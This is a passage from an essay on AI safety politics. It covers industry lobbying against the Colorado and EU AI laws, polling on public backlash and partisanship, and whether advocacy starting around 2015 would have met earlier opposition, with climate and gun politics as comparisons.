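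Governor Jared Polis, a Democrat, signed Colorado's AI act while expressing "reservations", according to *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* (2026) by EPIC, a privacy group that supported the law. Technology and business associations had opposed the act as vague and expensive, and they kept working to change it. Axios counted more than 100 companies and organizations that had hired about 150 lobbyists to shape it. Taft's *Colorado Act Legislation* reports that many in the industry said the act would make technology companies avoid doing business in the state.

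Legislators tried to amend the act in 2025, failed to agree, and moved its starting date from February to June 2026. On 14 May 2026, Polis signed a law that repealed and replaced it, so the original never took effect (Morrison Foerster, 2026). The replacement takes effect in January 2027. It still requires transparency and documentation, and gives consumers certain rights when automated tools "materially influence" important decisions (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency*, 2026). But it drops several of the original duties. The governor's office called the new law bipartisan and said it would keep Colorado "a top state for innovation and entrepreneurship" (MLex, *Colorado Gov. Polis signs legislation amending state's AI law*, 2026).

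An anti-discrimination law with no doomers behind it therefore fared worse than California's SB 53, which is about catastrophic risk and has been in force since January 2026. Opponents of the anti-discrimination law made many of the same arguments about cost, innovation and companies leaving the state. They also had an ideological complaint, even without doomers to object to. Trump's charge that the law might make models give false answers suited conservatives already angry about "woke" AI.

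The comparison has limits. Colorado's act would have applied to many ordinary employers, lenders and insurers, while SB 1047 covered only the makers of very large models, so many more businesses had reason to object to Colorado's. IBM and Microsoft generally supported Colorado's act, though they wanted changes, and the fight stayed mostly local until Trump and xAI took it up. Nobody founded a movement to resist algorithmic discrimination law or wrote a manifesto calling its supporters a cult. The advocates' manner may explain some of the extra bitterness in California, but it isn't needed to explain why an industry would spend two years weakening a law.

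### Resistance in Europe

One of the opposition's main arguments was in use before the 2023 campaign began. The European Commission proposed its AI Act in 2021, two years before the pause letter. Shortly before it released ChatGPT in November 2022, OpenAI told EU officials that the law should focus on the risks of AI's applications and not on the technology, according to Corporate Europe Observatory's *Byte by byte* (2023). Andreessen Horowitz and the critics of SB 1047 later made the same argument.

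Corporate Europe Observatory campaigns against corporate lobbying, but its meeting counts come from public records. Members of the European Parliament reported 67 meetings on AI in March 2023, the most in any month that year up to October. Two leading members proposed treating systems like ChatGPT as high-risk that month. The pause letter became public only at the end of March.

On 18 November 2023, Reuters reported that France, Germany and Italy had agreed to oppose binding rules for foundation models (Rinke 2023, *Germany, France and Italy reach agreement on future AI regulation*). Their joint paper proposed "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct", with no penalties at first. Developers would publish model cards, short documents describing what a model can do and where it fails. Volker Wissing, Germany's digital minister, said Europe had to regulate applications "if we want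 to play in the top AI league worldwide".

Two startups played a large part in this. Corporate Europe Observatory (2024) reports that Germany's Aleph Alpha had 12 meetings with ministers and state secretaries between June and November 2023, and that it argued for regulating only applications. France's Mistral had 22 employees and a well-connected lobbyist, Cédric O, a former French minister for digital affairs. While in office in 2022, O had said "we need more regulation". His position changed after he became an adviser to Mistral and acquired shares in it, when he wrote that the planned rules would in effect prevent Europeans from building large language models.

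The safety movement was present in Brussels, so Europe can't clearly show what happens without it. The Future of Life Institute had influenced some of the act's most disputed provisions, according to a Politico report that NEWS.am summarized, and some people in Brussels already suspected the institute of distracting from more urgent problems. The institute answered the three governments in *Protect the EU AI Act*, arguing that companies could ignore codes of conduct and that flaws in a model would spread to every product built on it. *Campaign against exemptions for Foundation Models in the EU AI Act* describes the effort that ControlAI, another safety group, made that winter.

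The three governments could therefore have attacked "doomers", but in the paper and the interviews that Rinke reported, they talked about competitiveness and "un-tested norms" instead. The rules also had defenders with different concerns. In Euronews (2023), the AI4People Institute, which works on AI ethics, called the self-regulation proposal "ridiculous". Corporate Europe Observatory complained that talk of existential risk had helped the big companies by giving them access to politicians and distracting attention from harms AI was already causing.

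Negotiators reached a deal in December. ControlAI says it defeated the exemption, while Corporate Europe Observatory says the big companies won. Each has a point, because the law kept binding rules for foundation models but most models faced only transparency requirements. Heavier duties applied above a computing-power threshold that only GPT-4 was thought to meet. Mistral's chief executive called the result "perfectly manageable".

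Suspicion of effective altruists has since grown more prominent in Brussels too. Bertuzzi (2026) notes in *Is effective altruism's catastrophist risk agenda shaping EU AI enforcement?* that many officials in the safety unit of the Commission's AI Office have links to the movement. That debate came more than two years after France, Germany and Italy tried to remove binding rules, so it can't explain their attempt.

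### Did the public turn against AI safety?

Warnings about backlash often assume that an overbearing campaign turns ordinary people against its cause. The best-known test of this idea, *Opinion Backlash and Public Attitudes* (Bishin, Hayes and colleagues, 2015), concerns gay rights. It defines backlash as a large, negative and lasting shift in opinion against a policy or group after some event threatens the status quo. This definition is narrower than any hostile reaction to a demand, because it requires people to change their minds.

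Bishin, Hayes and colleagues (2016) recruited 2,402 people online in June 2013 and randomly gave each of them one of four invented news stories. In one, a court legalized same-sex marriage in Oregon; in another, the state legislature did. The third was about a gay pride parade, and the fourth, about gun control, served as a comparison. Participants then answered questions about their feelings toward gay people, their support for same-sex marriage and how much the issue mattered to them. People who read about advances in gay rights did not become more hostile than those who read about guns. The same was true of evangelical Christians and others whom the researchers expected to react badly.

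The team soon ran a second test, using a real event. On 26 June the Supreme Court issued two rulings favorable to same-sex marriage, and over the next three days the team repeated the survey with new participants. UC Irvine's *Political science study co-authored by UCI debunks idea of public opinion backlash* (2015) reports no significant change. Three days is too short to detect a slow reaction, and people who take online surveys for money aren't typical voters, though the team also checked its results against larger surveys.

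Yet gay rights did meet organized opposition. In 2010, Iowa voters removed three judges who had ruled in favor of same-sex marriage, and journalists treated this as a classic backlash. Bishin, Hayes and colleagues (2020), in *Elite Mobilization*, compared campaign contributions in Iowa with those in other states and looked at how many voters skipped the judges' part of the ballot. They concluded that organized groups had mobilized people who already disagreed with the ruling. They also acknowledged that other studies had found drops in support after some court decisions, and that it is hard to design a test that separates backlash from mobilization.

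Opposition to AI safety rules looks much more like the work of organized groups than a public backlash. Polls don't show the drop in support for regulation that we would expect if the warnings of 2023 had turned the public against it. Public Citizen's *AI Polling Memo* (2026) cites a YouGov poll from September 2024 in which 72 percent of Americans wanted more regulation of the AI industry, up 15 points. In 2025, Gallup asked people to choose between keeping rules for AI safety and data security, even if that slowed development, and moving as fast as possible with fewer rules. Eighty percent chose the rules and 9 percent chose speed.

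The balance was similar in 2026. The Annenberg Public Policy Center found that 65 percent thought the government had done too little to regulate AI and 8 percent thought it had done too much. In July, 80 percent supported letting the federal government block a risky system, according to Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026). In a poll for the AI Policy Institute, only 16 percent of likely voters wanted to bar states from regulating AI.

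The institute and Public Citizen both favor regulation, and these polls asked different questions, so they don't show a clear trend. Many respondents also knew little about what the rules would involve, as the conflicting polls on SB 1047 showed. But pollsters with no stake in the matter also found large majorities. The Pew Research Center found that the share of Americans more concerned than excited about AI's growing use rose from 37 percent in 2021 to 52 percent in June 2026. Attitudes to AI did improve for two years before cooling in 2026, according to the Bentley-Gallup survey, but people can enjoy using a chatbot and still want safety tests.

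The advocates' manner could still have provoked the few hundred investors, executives and officials who did most of the organizing. Bishin and colleagues did not test this, and Andreessen's 2023 essay suggests it happened at least once. But advocates who soften their language to avoid alienating voters are addressing a problem that the polls don't show. The people who organized against them had much more reason than most voters to care what a rule would cost.

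### Would AI have become partisan anyway?

Another reply to Ngo is that almost nothing advocates did could have prevented polarization. A later online reviewer of his essay scored it at zero for this reason, arguing that Americans are so thoroughly sorted by party that any prominent issue will divide them unless the country changes its electoral system. On this view, the public attention advocates need to get laws passed also makes the issue partisan.

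The evidence for this is mixed. In June 2025, after two years of growing attention to AI, Republicans and Democrats were about equally worried about it (Pew Research Center's *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life*). The figures were 50 and 51 percent, according to the Pew text that Progressive Review (2026) reprinted. Republicans had been the more worried party in 2023, at about 59 percent, but their concern then fell while Democrats' rose.

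That nine-point fall is the closest thing in these polls to a backlash. It came as Trump and other Republican leaders were siding with the industry, and voters often follow their party's leaders. Bishin and colleagues mention research that found this pattern in attitudes toward transgender people. Republicans may also have worried less because their own party took over the government. Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than GOP* reports that by February 2026, Democrats had become more skeptical than Republicans of the government's ability to regulate AI. This was probably because they had less faith in Trump's government, rather than because they had lost faith in regulation itself.

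The size of the party gap depends on the question. When Annenberg asked whether the government had done too little, 77 percent of Democrats and 53 percent of Republicans agreed, a gap of 24 points. With Trump in office, those answers partly reflect opinions of him. The gap was only nine points when Gallup asked about keeping safety rules, and four when Navigator Research asked whether there should be more regulation. Navigator also found that 23 percent trusted Democrats more on AI and 25 percent trusted Republicans more, so neither party had a clear advantage on the issue. The parties disagreed more about how to regulate than about whether to. In a May 2026 Fox News poll, six in ten Democrats wanted to coordinate with other countries, while six in ten Republicans wanted the United States to act alone.

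Politicians did not split neatly along party lines either. Democrats helped defeat SB 1047, Republican governors and activists helped defeat the moratorium on state laws, and the industry's super PACs gave to both parties. In September 2026, when AI was a bigger political issue than ever, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar were negotiating a bill that would have let the government block unsafe models.

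## Would earlier advocacy have met the same opposition sooner?

Even if costly rules meet opposition no matter who proposes them, AI safety advocates might have gained by asking for rules earlier, when companies had less to lose. Or they might only have provoked the same opposition sooner.

Around 2015, advocates could have launched a public campaign like the one they ran in 2023, warning openly about extinction, briefing legislators and asking for binding rules. Or they could have quietly built institutions by helping governments hire technical experts, develop safety tests and write standards, without trying to alarm anybody. Both scenarios assume that the technology would have developed at the same pace, with ChatGPT still appearing in November 2022 and investment still growing very fast afterward. Landau-Taylor would dispute this assumption because he thinks early warnings helped inspire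 people to build powerful AI.

Advocates did a little policy work and a little public advocacy. A participant in *Why was the AI Alignment community so unprepared*, a 2023 LessWrong discussion, gave the example of Jason Matheny, who co-chaired the task force that wrote the US government's AI strategy in 2016, founded Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology in 2018, and later ran RAND. Some famous people also warned the public, and the replies show how critics behaved before there was much to oppose.

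### Early warnings and their critics

In January 2016 the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank that promotes new technology, gave its annual Luddite Award to "alarmists" who had warned of an AI apocalypse. They received 27 percent of a public vote among ten nominees (ITIF 2016). ITIF's president, Robert Atkinson, blamed Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking for frightening policymakers and the public, and he thought this fear would reduce support for research. He wanted the country to be "accelerating AI development" instead.

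Andreessen made much the same complaint seven years later, so the argument existed long before the pause letter. But AI was only one of ITIF's concerns. The other nominees included states that banned red light cameras and the paper industry, which opposed electronic labels.

Musk gave critics more to object to in July 2017, when he called AI "the greatest risk we face as a civilization" at a meeting of the National Governors Association and asked for swift government intervention (Morris, 2017, *Elon Musk Says Artificial Intelligence Is the ‘Greatest Risk We Face’*). NPR's *Musk's Warning Sparks Call For Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2017) reported that John Hickenlooper, the Democratic governor of Colorado, thought about Musk's remarks more than anything else he heard that weekend. Doug Ducey, the Republican governor of Arizona, was surprised that anyone would propose regulations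 "before we know exactly what we're dealing with".

When two governors pressed Musk for details, he said that government should first learn more about the technology, according to SBS News' *Elon Musk talks cars, and humanity's fate* (2017). He had a more definite request in private, where his meetings with three governors touched on whether Tesla could sell cars directly to customers, according to CBS News' *Elon Musk Talks Cars And Humanity's Fate With Governors*. By August he was suggesting that governments study AI, which Korosec (2017) called a dose of pragmatism in *Elon Musk Thinks Governments Should Study Artificial Intelligence*.

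Mark Zuckerberg responded eight days after Musk's speech, when a viewer of his live broadcast asked about Musk's remarks. He called people who "drum up these doomsday scenarios" negative and "pretty irresponsible" (Lui, 2017, *Mark Zuckerberg Says Elon Musk Is Drumming Up ‘Doomsday Scenarios’*). Musk replied on Twitter that Zuckerberg's understanding of the subject was "limited". Zuckerberg then publicized a prizewinning paper by Facebook's AI researchers, according to Fortune's *Mark Zuckerberg Argues Against Elon Musk's View of Artificial Intelligence Again* (2017).

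Zuckerberg and Yann LeCun were already dismissing these fears in 2017, when no bill threatened Facebook (now Meta), so they probably didn't adopt that view just to defeat SB 1047.

Neither Zuckerberg nor ITIF later founded an organization to fight AI safety advocates. Facebook could easily have paid for one, but Musk had asked for regulation in general and then for more study, which would have cost Facebook nothing.

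The companies also had a gentler way to deal with public fear. In September 2016, Amazon, Facebook, Google, IBM and Microsoft announced the Partnership on AI, a nonprofit that would recommend good practices. Parloff (2016), in *AI Partnership Launched by Amazon, Facebook, Google, IBM, and Microsoft*, thought they partly wanted to calm people down. The companies said the partnership did "not intend to lobby" governments. The Future of Life Institute, which later organized the pause letter, called the partnership exciting (Conn, 2016, *The Biggest Companies in AI Partner to Keep AI Safe*). If there had been a public campaign in those years, companies might likewise have invited its leaders onto committees instead of attacking them.

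Some of the same companies organized quickly where they faced actual rules. In April 2016, Google, Uber, Lyft, Ford and Volvo launched a coalition to lobby for a single federal standard on self-driving cars. *Google, Uber in coalition to promote self-driving cars* (2016) reported that legislators in 23 states had introduced bills on self-driving cars in the previous two years, and that five states had passed them. The head of Google's project told senators about a "growing patchwork of state laws", a complaint the industry later made about AI. Government Technology's *Google, Uber, Ford and Others Launch Self-Driving Car Lobbying Group* noted that federal and state regulators were developing rules at the time. The coalition did not oppose all regulation, because its members needed laws that allowed their cars on the road. But it formed without anyone calling self-driving cars a threat to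 human survival.

### What opponents had to fight before ChatGPT

Meyer and Staggenborg argue that a countermovement arises when a movement shows signs of success, it threatens someone's interests, and its opponents have political allies. Between 2015 and 2017, AI safety advocates had press coverage and an interested governor, but no bill. Investment in AI startups was still small. Parloff reports a record of more than $1 billion in one quarter of 2016, and Leading the Future's launch money in 2025, about $100 million, would have been almost a tenth of that. The five companies in the partnership had far more at stake because they already used AI in their products, but nobody was proposing to stop them. Opponents could easily have found a political ally, since Ducey told Musk that he had spent much of his time in office trying to get rid of regulations.

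From 2018 to 2021, the advocates' successes were mostly quiet ones, such as Matheny's center at Georgetown, and American companies saw little reason to lobby more. In *Generative Influence*, a report for Public Citizen, Tanglis and O'Grady (2026) counted the federal lobbyists who reported working on AI, self-driving vehicles or data centers. There were 1,311 in 2020, 1,269 in 2021, 1,332 in 2022 and 2,210 in 2023. About one in ten federal lobbyists was already working on these subjects before 2023, so companies had interests to defend. Trump's first administration, in office until January 2021, would have been a natural ally against new regulation. But companies did not yet face a movement that looked likely to win something from Congress. In Europe, where the Commission proposed a binding law in 2021, OpenAI was lobbying before it released ChatGPT.

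The founders of effective accelerationism organized in 2022, when they had no bill to fight, no important political ally and little money. Effective altruism's ideas and donors alarmed them before there was much of a public campaign, which suggests that quiet institution-building can also provoke opposition. If those donors had paid for many more experts in government from 2015, somebody might have noticed the pattern by 2018 and written an article like the one Politico published in 2023. The accusation of hidden influence would then have come sooner, though perhaps with fewer investors ready to use it.

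### Climate and guns

Climate policy shows how fast an industry can organize when it expects binding limits. In June 1989, a year after James Hansen's testimony to Congress, the National Association of Manufacturers set up the Global Climate Coalition with 16 member organizations. Brulle (2022), in *Advocating inaction*, found that the coalition listed 43 members by July and 79 two years later. Environmentalists had little time to act before it formed, because their own international network also dates from 1989, according to *Organising to Influence the Global Politics of Climate Change*.

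It is less clear what provoked the coalition. Brulle cites research finding that industry was reacting to what it saw as a "very alarmist presentation" by Hansen, which supports the idea that alarming language causes backlash. But an international treaty, the Montreal Protocol, had also just forced companies to cut chemicals that damage the ozone layer, and legislators were already proposing to reduce carbon emissions by 20 percent by 2000. The coalition attacked this proposal in its first economic study, predicting that it would raise industry's power costs by 20 percent and households' by 15 percent.

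The coalition's later behavior suggests that binding rules mattered more to its members than alarm about the climate. In 1992 it urged the Senate to approve the UN climate treaty, which contained no mandatory cuts, but it later fought hard against the Kyoto Protocol, which required them. Once the Senate seemed certain to reject Kyoto, the members would not pay for another large campaign. One official recalled that "the appetite just wasn't there". Several big companies had already left, and the coalition announced its end in January 2002, after President George W. Bush had withdrawn from the protocol.

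The coalition was also cheap. It recorded total spending of $8.3 million, although a related publicity campaign in 1997 cost another $13 million. AI companies in 2016 could have afforded that many times over. So an early AI safety campaign that came close to winning a law costly to them could have faced organized opposition within a year, well before the fortunes of the ChatGPT era.

One big weakness of the comparison is that coal companies and electric utilities made money from the activity Congress was proposing to limit, while a 2016 AI rule that applied only to systems far more capable than any then in existence would not have reduced any company's revenue.

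Gun politics is better evidence about how long each side can keep going. *Growth and Decline of Opposing Movements*, which covers 1945 to 2015, found that steadier revenue kept the gun rights movement growing longer than the gun control movement. Gun rights groups also depended much less on events that drew public attention. David Meyer, who helped write the standard theory of countermovements, and his coauthor Laschever described the result in a newspaper article, *Three reasons the U.S. hasn’t passed more gun regulations* (Meyer and Laschever 2021). Supporters of gun control tend to mobilize after a notorious shooting and then lose momentum, while the National Rifle Association and its allies remain strong.

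AI safety advocates in 2015 were gaining patient donors, but no event comparable to a mass shooting had drawn attention to their cause. A public campaign would have had to keep people interested for seven years without a disaster or a product as startling as ChatGPT. Steady funding is better suited to quiet work, such as employing engineers in government, which doesn't depend on the news. However, the technology companies had even steadier revenue and could wait until a rule became likely before opposing it. Some donors were also unreliable, as Bankman-Fried's collapse in 2022 showed.

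### The case for starting early

Hickenlooper made the main argument for starting early when he explained Musk's reasoning to NPR. Once government starts regulating something, he said, "everyone's got a self-interest", and a rule takes something away from a person who already has it. In 2016 a duty to test very large general-purpose models before release would have taken almost nothing from anyone, because no company was selling such a model. Companies would have planned their products around the duty from the start. Investors would have known about it before investing, so they could not easily have called it a sudden attack on their business.

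Experts also take years to train. If agencies had begun hiring their own specialists in 2016, legislators could have asked public employees for advice instead of relying on fellows paid by a donor. Government testers would have had several more years of practice before examining models that could help with hacking or biological weapons. A government testing institution might also have lasted, since even NIST's young AI Safety Institute outlasted Biden's order.

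An early start could also have made the 2023 requests less shocking. In the LessWrong discussion, a researcher at an AI company recalled expecting advocates to ask for a little more each year as they convinced more people. Instead, the public heard about a moratorium within months of first using a chatbot. Eight years of smaller requests, starting with incident reports, might have won over people like Zoe Lofgren, the Democrat who opposed SB 1047 but favored other technology rules. They probably would not have won over Andreessen, who wanted no special rules for developing AI.

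### The case for waiting

The field's main donor, Open Philanthropy, took the dangers of publicity seriously in 2016. Its head, Karnofsky, announced in *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence* that AI risk would be a major priority that year, but warned that it would be easy to do harm. He believed that efforts to publicize the risks had already contributed to inaccurate press coverage, which could lead to "premature and/or counterproductive regulation".

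In 2016, advocates would have struggled to say what regulation should require. The best-known AI system of that year played the board game Go. Many researchers expected the danger to come from a single program that rapidly improved itself, and some hoped to prove mathematically that a design was safe. One participant in the LessWrong discussion argued that a media plan from those years "would go stale every couple of years". A law based on these ideas might have missed chatbots completely, or it might have covered all software that learns from data. The broader law would have threatened the search and advertising businesses of Google and Facebook, and could have united the industry against safety rules in 2017.

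Earlier advocacy could also have damaged advocates' credibility. If they had spent 2015 telling every legislator that AI might kill everyone, they would have had little evidence to support the warning by 2021. Opponents could have quoted the old warnings when the advocates came back with better evidence. Good timing was hard even for people who were watching closely. A participant from the Center for AI Safety said he had held back a finished paper for months to publish it after GPT-4 appeared, and later he still thought it had come out about a year too early.

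An early campaign might also have made AI a partisan issue sooner, though this may happen to any prominent issue. *The current bottleneck is political will, not research*, a 2026 essay whose author runs an advocacy think tank, dismisses this kind of worry. It estimates that American AI safety groups employ about 3.6 researchers for every advocate, and blames this partly on donors' fear that advocacy will backfire. It argues that advocates have little left to spoil, because AI policy is already partisan and the existing rules are already flawed. This is a reasonable argument for more advocacy in 2026, but it doesn't support the case for advocacy in 2015, when AI policy was not yet partisan.

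### Briefing lawmakers in Britain

Gabriel Alfour devised the plan under which ControlAI, the group that had campaigned over Europe's AI Act, briefs British lawmakers one at a time about the risk of human extinction from AI. In *The Spectre Haunting the AI Safety Community* (2026), he argues that AI safety people were always wrong to fear speaking openly. He says they spent a decade finding sophisticated reasons not to tell the public and politicians what they believed, which left them "10 years too late" and gave the AI companies a head start.

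His evidence is that lawmakers listened, although policy experts had told him that politicians would not be receptive to talk of superintelligence or extinction. ControlAI briefed more than 150 lawmakers between November 2024 and February 2026. In the same period, 112 lawmakers signed a statement that mentions extinction and asks for binding rules on the most powerful AI systems. *Should AI be formally recognized as a national and global security threat?* (Ahmed, 2026) reports that the number had passed 125 by the end of July. The House of Lords held two debates on the subject in January.

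The experts were evidently too pessimistic about what a politician would sign in 2025, but a campaigner in 2015 would have had much less evidence to show people. Alfour writes that the evidence he shares most often is the Center for AI Safety's extinction statement, which the heads of the leading AI companies signed in 2023. *What we learned from briefing 70 lawmakers on the threat*, an earlier ControlAI account, also cites warnings from AI developers as a reason one lawmaker in three agreed to sign. In 2015 there was no such statement, and Anthropic did not exist. A campaigner then could have cited Hawking and Musk, as journalists did, and explained a theory about machines nobody knew how to build.

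The signatures are also less impressive than the total suggests. A reader of Alfour's essay counted only 35 of the 650 members of the House of Commons among the signatories. The other signatories sat in the Lords or in the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures. The reader looked up five of the 35 and found that only one had spoken publicly about superintelligence. That same month, 33 members of the Commons had signed a motion about chatbots and mental health, so it may not be hard to get that many signatures on a complaint about AI. Some supporters have other reasons to sign. Luciana Berger, who leads the campaign in the Lords, told Ahmed that she also wanted serious investment in British AI, because the country depends on American and Chinese models.

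Most importantly for the comparison with 2015, a signature costs companies nothing. Alfour has shown that many lawmakers will listen, but ControlAI has not yet tested whether opponents would organize against a law, though it may soon. *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach?* describes an amendment on catastrophic AI risk that 11 members from three parties co-sponsored, but the Commons had not considered it when the study appeared. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* reports that Britain's broader AI bill has stalled. It also expresses doubt that occasional political pressure lasts long enough to produce good safeguards, and the gun study gives some reason for that doubt.

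### What an early start could have changed

AI would have become an enormous business after ChatGPT no matter when the advocacy began. Meta would still have wanted to publish its models' weights, and Andreessen Horowitz would still have had startups to protect, so both would probably have fought a bill like SB 1047 in 2024 even if advocates had been campaigning since 2015. But an earlier start could have changed what the bill's opponents faced.

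A public campaign starting in 2015 would most likely have met ridicule and a polite hearing from committees for several years. Organized opposition would have come sooner than it did only if the campaign had come close to winning binding rules sooner. In that case, advocates would have had a chance to pass a law while it affected few companies, a better position than they had in 2024. A bigger danger than early opposition was that the campaign would win nothing and use up people's patience.

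Quiet work in government looks like the better choice for 2015. It didn't depend on dramatic events, it could adjust as the technology changed, and a modest testing office would have cost companies little. Advocates could have reduced the risk of scandal by asking Congress to fund permanent staff and by disclosing all private donations. The main limitation of this approach is that testers can report a dangerous model but can't stop its release without a law. Advocates would eventually have had to ask for that law, which would have given companies a reason to organize.
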